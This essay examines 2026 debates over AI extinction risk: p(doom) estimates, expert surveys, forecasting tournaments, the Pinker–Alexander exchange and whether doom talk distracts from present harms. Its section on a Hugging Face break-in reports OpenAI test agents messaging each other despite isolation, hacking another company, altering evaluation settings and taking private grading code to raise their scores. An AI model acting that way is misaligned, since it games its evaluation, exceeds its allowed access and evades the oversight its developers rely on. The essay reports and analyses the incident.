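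Luck may also have helped Coxon's claim spread. Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. In a related process, people who see that many others have endorsed a belief stop relying on their own judgement and copy the crowd. Details as small as the hour of posting, or which account shares a post first, can start such a process. Neither mechanism depends on whether the claim is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. With a single case to study, nobody can tell how much was due to luck and how much to the public's mood. The two also interact, because an angry audience makes a cascade easier to start.

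The reaction went well beyond technology circles. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, prepared a briefing for other senators. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board that Wednesday. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

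### The complaint that it told readers nothing to do

Forlini writes that a friend who reports on the arts asked her what she thought of the coming AI apocalypse and what to do about it, and that she found no answer in Coxon's thread. Coxon named no project to shut down, no executive to remove and no law that might help. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that fear without specifics would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't a whistleblower, because he revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

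Coxon asked only his former colleagues to act. He urged researchers at the laboratories to think about what the next few years would feel like and to "call for different conditions" instead of telling themselves that it was happening anyway. This was a demanding request, but it applied to only a few thousand people. The other hundred million or so in his audience had to decide for themselves what to do, and some told each other to phone their legislators.

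Lorenz's demand for proof of negligence partly misses the point. Coxon claimed that everyone in the race behaves as the competition requires, and a leaked email showing one bad decision would not have proved that. But without more detail, readers could not tell which of the companies' practices he thought worst or what would have satisfied him. Axios took the warnings seriously but still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini herself disagreed that he had done more harm than good. She thought a vague statement might make it easier for other employees to speak, since they would not have to bring proof, but she wanted the next statements to be more specific.

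### "Not a safe AI company"

The next large statement, published by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November 2026, did name a company. It said that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Coxon had said much the same ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's sentence on extinction in 2023. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous.

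The Next Web's report of that day, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, describes signers ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The computer scientist Judea Pearl signed, along with Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised both the pause letter and the call for prohibition. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced, also signed. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

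These people could not have agreed on a probability of extinction, but they did not need to, because the statement concerns the gap between what Anthropic says and what it does. A researcher who believes the company's warnings can object that it does not act on them, while an accelerationist who thinks the warnings are false can object to the company spreading them.

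## How far can the predictions be trusted?

The signers of the statement about Anthropic didn't need a probability of extinction, but a government deciding how much to give up for safety can't do without one so easily. It needs to know how reliable the published p(doom) figures are, and whether it can act sensibly if they are unreliable.

### Where the numbers come from

Most p(doom) figures are personal judgements. People weigh the arguments and choose a number that matches how worried they are. In a recent BBC interview Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, as Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

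A more careful method is to split the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act capably in the world, an 80% chance that they will have strong reasons to build them, and a 40% chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. He then estimated a 65% chance that some misaligned systems will seek power in very damaging ways, a 40% chance that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and a 95% chance that such a loss will amount to an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the product is about 5%. Critics can see which steps they disagree with, but small disagreements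 compound. Raising both 40% estimates to 60% brings the total to almost 12%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

Whatever method produced them, the figures tend to lose their definitions as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe. Critics make similar mistakes. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Evan Hubinger's estimate sounds more scientific than it is, but gives its deadline as 2030, when Hubinger had said the next decade.

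### Surveys and tournaments

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences several times since 2016. The 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome at least a 10% chance.

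The newest survey round, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, reports the results in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). More than half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The first figure is at or slightly above the top of the 2023 range, so concern may have grown a little, or the choice of question may explain the difference.

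The researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was worded. In 2023 they expected an even chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Given this inconsistency about automation, the researchers' estimates of extinction risk are unlikely to be precise.

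Survey respondents also answer quickly and gain nothing by being right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes how 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-range questions about world events, made forecasts alone and then in teams. They argued for months and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. On questions that nobody could settle in time, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

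The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument had hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

Two follow-up studies looked for the reason. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants work through the question for eight weeks. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. But when asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% to a severely bad outcome from AI, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about speed. The second follow-up, in 2025, scored the tournament's short-range predictions. Superforecasters had given AI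 a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Neither side could claim to have the better forecasters, because participants who did well on such questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, who in May and June 2026 put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Four leading AI models, asked a similar question in September, gave medians of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%, with individual answers for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. These numbers are less at odds with the AI Impacts survey than they seem, because the panel's question counts only mass death before a deadline, while the survey's also covers people who survive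 but lose control of their future.

### Ignorance as an explanation

Yann LeCun puts p(doom) below 1% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. To find out why such estimates differ, Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 answers, which fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others were overstating the risk of catastrophe. The rest expected something more like an agent, which might come to protect itself and resist control. The clusters were loose, though. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks overstated, so at least about a fifth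 must have held both views.

Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting it.

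But people who already worry about the risks have more reason to read about them, so the worry could lead to the knowledge rather than result from it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. And a sceptic could argue that worry comes from knowing too little, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

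Nobody has yet shown that teaching sceptics the arguments about AI risk makes them worry. Only the survey's randomised reading test could have separated cause from effect. Each participant read one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, a vivid near-future passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a WIRED article on AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. They rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the four texts had about the same effect. Only 87 people got that far, roughly 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

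### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no reference class of similar past cases. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and tested physics, but no tested theory connects the properties of an AI system to human extinction. The third way is to trust the judgement of forecasters, who earn their reputations on elections and wars. Those happen often enough for others to check the results, whereas nobody has a track record of predicting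 extinctions.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% was the better estimate of the risk of human extinction. Nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would favour the lower figure only by a factor of 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03, because both groups thought survival very likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's hunch is not enough. They want governments to choose measures that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

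The philosopher Huw Price had already answered part of this in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its boosters. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued for hours against the launch, but managers overruled them. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Price argues that risk managers always work with rough, disputed probabilities and cannot wait for better ones when doing nothing is also a choice. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers guessed about 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

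So rough expert judgement can be much better than an official figure. But the shuttle engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI forecasters have no superintelligence to examine. Price shows that rough probabilities can be usable, but not that the ones about superintelligence are.

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, is trying to supply a track record indirectly through a Forecasting Research Institute project in which AI models also forecast smaller disasters, down to a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths. Such events may happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored, and we may learn something from them about larger disasters. AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open problem how far that skill carries over to unusual questions,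 and extinction is a very unusual one.

Harford doubts that even an accurate figure would help much. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Similarly, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 5% whether to guard against engineered viruses, runaway agents or something else.

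Any of these figures would be hard to defend to the nearest factor of ten. They are still evidence against both zero and certainty, since few people with good records and detailed knowledge who have considered the question chose either.

### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often say that people who warn about AI have raised false alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places them in a long tradition. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These examples show that eminent people can be confidently wrong. But the record of extinction warnings can only contain false alarms, because nobody would survive to record a true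 one. Fear of nuclear war may also have helped to prevent it.

Predictions about AI that can be checked are hard to find. The pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and Yudkowsky's article in Time gave no dates. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043. The passing of time has therefore neither refuted these warnings nor supported them. The clearest failed prediction is still the warning about GPT-2, which concerned spam and fake news.

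Predictions about what AI will be able to do are easier to check, and most arguments for catastrophe depend on them. Benjamin Todd, who had forecast rapid progress, compared some of them with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The "task horizon" is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

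| Who predicted | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | An OpenAI model solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026 |
| Todd, from August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, from August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
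| Most forecasters | A task horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 | Models reached it in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |

*AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by Alexander, describes AI overtaking people within a few years and, in one of its endings, killing them. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, though revenue has grown faster than it predicted. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

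Sceptics did worse at predicting capability. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Cal Newport argued in The New Yorker that progress in large language models seemed to have stalled and that making them bigger no longer improved them as much as it had. Pretraining loss was falling slowly at the time, which gave his argument some support, but it has since begun to fall faster, and the results in the table came after his article. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

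Sceptics can claim one success. Like most forecasters, they expected AI to have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

The people who expected fast progress have earned some trust about capability, but they may still be wrong about danger, and the table has no evidence on whether capable systems would act against their makers. It does give reason to trust the surveys less. Campaigners quote extinction estimates from the same researchers who expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until 2054. The researchers' error could mean that those estimates are too low, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare, or too high, because models can now do things they thought were decades away and no catastrophe has followed.

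### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking for information on how OpenAI would score the test more than for the answers. In a further statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

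This counts against the view that AI systems will remain tools without aims of their own, which 37% of Field's respondents held. The agents attacked another company without being told to, because it helped with their task, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. They also cooperated in large numbers despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

The break-in is much weaker evidence for extinction. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking exercise, so an attack was a more obvious option than it would be in ordinary use. The agents were trying to get a good score, and nothing METR reported suggests that they were seeking power over people or could have kept it. In Carlsmith's calculation, the incident bears mainly on the fourth step, that some misaligned systems will seek power in very damaging ways. Treating the incident as proof of that step would raise the step's probability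 from 65% to 100%, but the total only from 5% to about 8%.

It also gives some support to Clara Collier's objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, since developers saw a serious failure in systems too weak to do lasting damage.

### Acting on a low probability

Price's main argument doesn't depend on a precise p(doom). The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and his title is meant as a slogan for this principle. He directs the argument at the journal Nature, whose editors in 2023 dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He places the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly dismissing it could be fatal, while investigating it needlessly would only waste effort. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.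 The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher.

A simple calculation shows what this does and doesn't justify. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would bring, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C what the measure costs. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r × L)

Suppose C is 1 and L is 1,000. A measure that halves the risk (r = 0.5) is worth its cost if p is above 1/500, or 0.2%. A measure that removes only a hundredth of the risk (r = 0.01) is worth its cost if p is above 1/10, or 10%.

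With these values, someone who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% and someone who believes the AI experts' 3% should both accept the first measure and reject the second. They disagree only about measures that remove between roughly 3% and 26% of the risk. Much of the debate is therefore about p when it should be about r. Estimates of r are scarce, though the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect preliminary forecasts for different policies. The value of r can even be negative, since a pause in one country might allow a less careful developer elsewhere to take the lead.

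The usual objection is that such reasoning could justify too much. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs losing the money. If L is a billion in the formula, a measure that halves the risk is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 500 million. Anyone could justify banning almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The same reasoning could justify racing to build AI, on the slim chance that it would save humanity from some other disaster.

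Price accepts that this is a reasonable point but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply works only if the claimed probabilities count as evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. How much the quality of the estimates matters depends on the policy. Testing models and reporting incidents are cheap enough to be worth doing even if p is low and poorly known. It matters a great deal for a worldwide ban that governments enforce with air strikes, because C is enormous.

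### Pinker against Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander publicly challenged Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs and do little to find the truth, but he repeated that he found most doom scenarios preposterous. The two have since argued in writing.

Pinker argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that increases from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He also holds that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If so, an AI planning to kill everyone would have to test its plan in the physical world, where people might notice. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he also argued that intelligence is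 the ability to reach goals and does not determine what the goals are. In his view, humans combine cleverness with a desire for dominance because of how they evolved, and engineers need not build that desire into a machine.

Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has given a compelling reason why progress should level off just below humans. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, rats and other animals, and AI models. For example, he says the models that translate best also write the best sonnets, often without special training.

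He also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums about trophies on a table, but GPT-4 could do them. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially", at a time when chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. An opponent chose these examples, but the predictions were badly wrong.

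Alexander has the stronger argument about capability, because an AI can be uneven and far from omniscient and still outdo people at most things that matter. But his case that AI will surpass humans does not establish that it will kill them. That conclusion requires further claims about the AI's goals and about people's failure to stop it. Pinker is right that intelligence does not entail a desire for power. The more careful version of the worry is that power is useful for almost any goal, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing only a test score.

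Pinker and Alexander disagree most about the numbers. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Pinker also mocks *AI 2027* by pointing out that its authors' most likely year was then about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes from the scenario sets the killing in mid-2030, and 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of AI that surpasses people. Pinker's description of such probabilities as "moods with decimal points", which Robbins quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), is fairer, since Alexander has no method that would let a doubter check his range.

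Robbins, whose piece is a satire in Ayn Rand's voice, also observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but neither wants a ban. For modest precautions, then, it makes little difference which of them is right about the probability. It would matter for a measure as drastic as a long worldwide pause, which a one-in-four chance might justify but a one-in-a-thousand chance would not.

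## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether the warnings are true. Other critics think the warnings do damage even when sincere, because people who worry about extinction pay less attention to the wrongful arrests, fraud and underpaid labour that AI already contributes to. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this claim the distraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the warnings' effects, so an estimate of p(doom) can't confirm it or rule it out.

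### Who makes the argument

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its support. Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied that month in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they had themselves called in 2021 for ways to tell real from synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They considered it dangerous to be distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse, because such talk leads people to trust a chatbot's output too readily and to blame the machine for what its makers do. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency,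 accountability and exploitative working conditions. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

In an editorial that June, the journal Nature asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two main reasons. The first is that countries that believe in an all-powerful technology will race to build it, which attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes war with AI-powered weapons more likely. The second is that the doomsday story lets a small group of executives and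 technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

That summer, Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender made the fullest case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They argue that companies publish poor research suggesting that their models are intelligent, that "AI doomers" then cite this research, and that regulators end up looking at imaginary scenarios. They also repeat Bender's earlier claim that language models understand nothing. That claim has become harder to defend, but the examples of harm don't depend on it, since a landlord's software can discriminate whether or not it understands anything.

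The argument became prominent again after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they said, but complains that journalists didn't ask Hubinger how he had arrived at his 10% figure. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy expert at University College London, who argues that such claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers even if nobody intends it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for a slowdown just as Americans of different political views were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) reports that Gebru also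 restated her position that month.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. This complaint is easily confused with the one about distraction, but it is different. If so, the warnings would add to present harm directly, by making people trust AI too much, even if everybody was paying close attention to that harm.

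### Three things the warnings might take away

Talk of extinction could distract from present harms in several ways. People who read about it might worry less about problems such as biased hiring software. Newspapers and parliaments might give extinction space and time that they would otherwise have given to those problems. Foundations and talented researchers might turn to superintelligence, leaving less money and fewer people for everything else. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, the public might still worry about biased hiring software while legislators ignore it, which would do little to help rejected applicants.

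Most critics have the second and third losses in mind. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, for instance, ethicists accuse industry leaders of monopolising the global discussion and blame reporters for inviting them to speak. But critics seldom explain how the diversion works. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google, is an exception. It first argues that attention and resources are limited. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics can't consider every risk at once, and funding goes to whatever society has decided is a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a subject that becomes prominent tends to become more so.

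They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is improbable. Humanity spends little on preventing such a strike because a large programme would take resources from problems such as climate change. They object to making research on extinction a "global priority", the phrase in the one-sentence statement of May 2023, but they don't want the research to stop. They also describe a case where the two concerns lead to opposite rules. Limiting the open release of models might help to prevent an uncontrollable system, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

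The public's limited attention doesn't by itself prove that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If extinction gets more attention, something else must get less, but that could be football or tax policy. Alarm about one danger of AI might even make people curious about its other dangers. We need experiments and records to find out which of these happens.

### Three experiments with headlines

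Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first kind of distraction, the effect on an individual's concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants, and registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

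Each experiment had four groups of participants. One read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

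The participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked participants to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures, with capability rated on both the 5-point and 10-point scales. Hoes and Gilardi also collected other outcomes in the first two studies, including a ranking of risks and willingness to sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis relies on capability, likelihood and impact.

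The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. On the ten-point scale, the rise in Study 3 was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

If the distraction hypothesis is right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in those ratings. The adjusted P-value measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, corrected for the testing of 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

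| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
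| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe in the other harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, whose P-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. That is hardly weaker evidence than a P-value of 0.049, so the threshold is no reason to ignore the fall. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt, because it asked more people the same question and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. However, Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it would have missed an effect confined to the British half of Study 2.

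The impact question also seems to have been a poor measure. Participants in Study 3 rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. They rated immediate harms clearly higher on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

### What headlines cannot test

These results are good evidence against the claim that a few stories about extinction make individuals care less about bias or job loss. They are weak evidence about effects on agendas or budgets. The control group read nothing about AI, so the extinction headlines did not displace another story, as they would have on a newspaper's front page. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while a minister with time for one bill has to choose.

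The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, while critics are worried about years of coverage. The people who set agendas are editors, legislators and foundation directors. An editor may lead with extinction because it attracts readers, even if those readers tell a pollster they are more worried about fraud. Hoes and Gilardi are fairly careful in their text, where they say they found no direct effect on public concern, but their title makes a broader claim.

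### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, took on the wider argument. They noticed that critics had made it mainly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, so they wrote out a version that anyone could check:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer debate towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
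2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both impressed investors and alarmed the people who warn of extinction. More money in the industry could also pay for work on present harms.

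Executives are prominent too, though academics and many others signed the one-sentence statement with them. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy on their own products while playing down the dangers. People seem to listen to executives because of their wealth and power, whatever they say about risk. Swoboda and colleagues grant that executives' lobbying for self-regulation can draw attention from present harms, but regard such lobbying as normal for companies in a market.

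On the third effect, they found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future, and added that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. In July 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company wants everyone to talk about those risks.

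In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. A law that applied only once AI reached some future ability could neglect present harms, but politicians mostly did not take that approach.

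They reject the second premise as well, because attention is not always zero-sum. But they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove racist and abusive text from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported.

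Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. This matters less than it would for a survey, because readers can check the paper's reasoning, but he and his colleagues chose its few examples, and some are now out of date. Doubting that companies steered debate towards future risks was reasonable in 2025, but it is harder now that three of their chief executives have called for a slowdown within a week of one another. It is still unclear whether the executives drew attention away from anything else, and why they made those calls.

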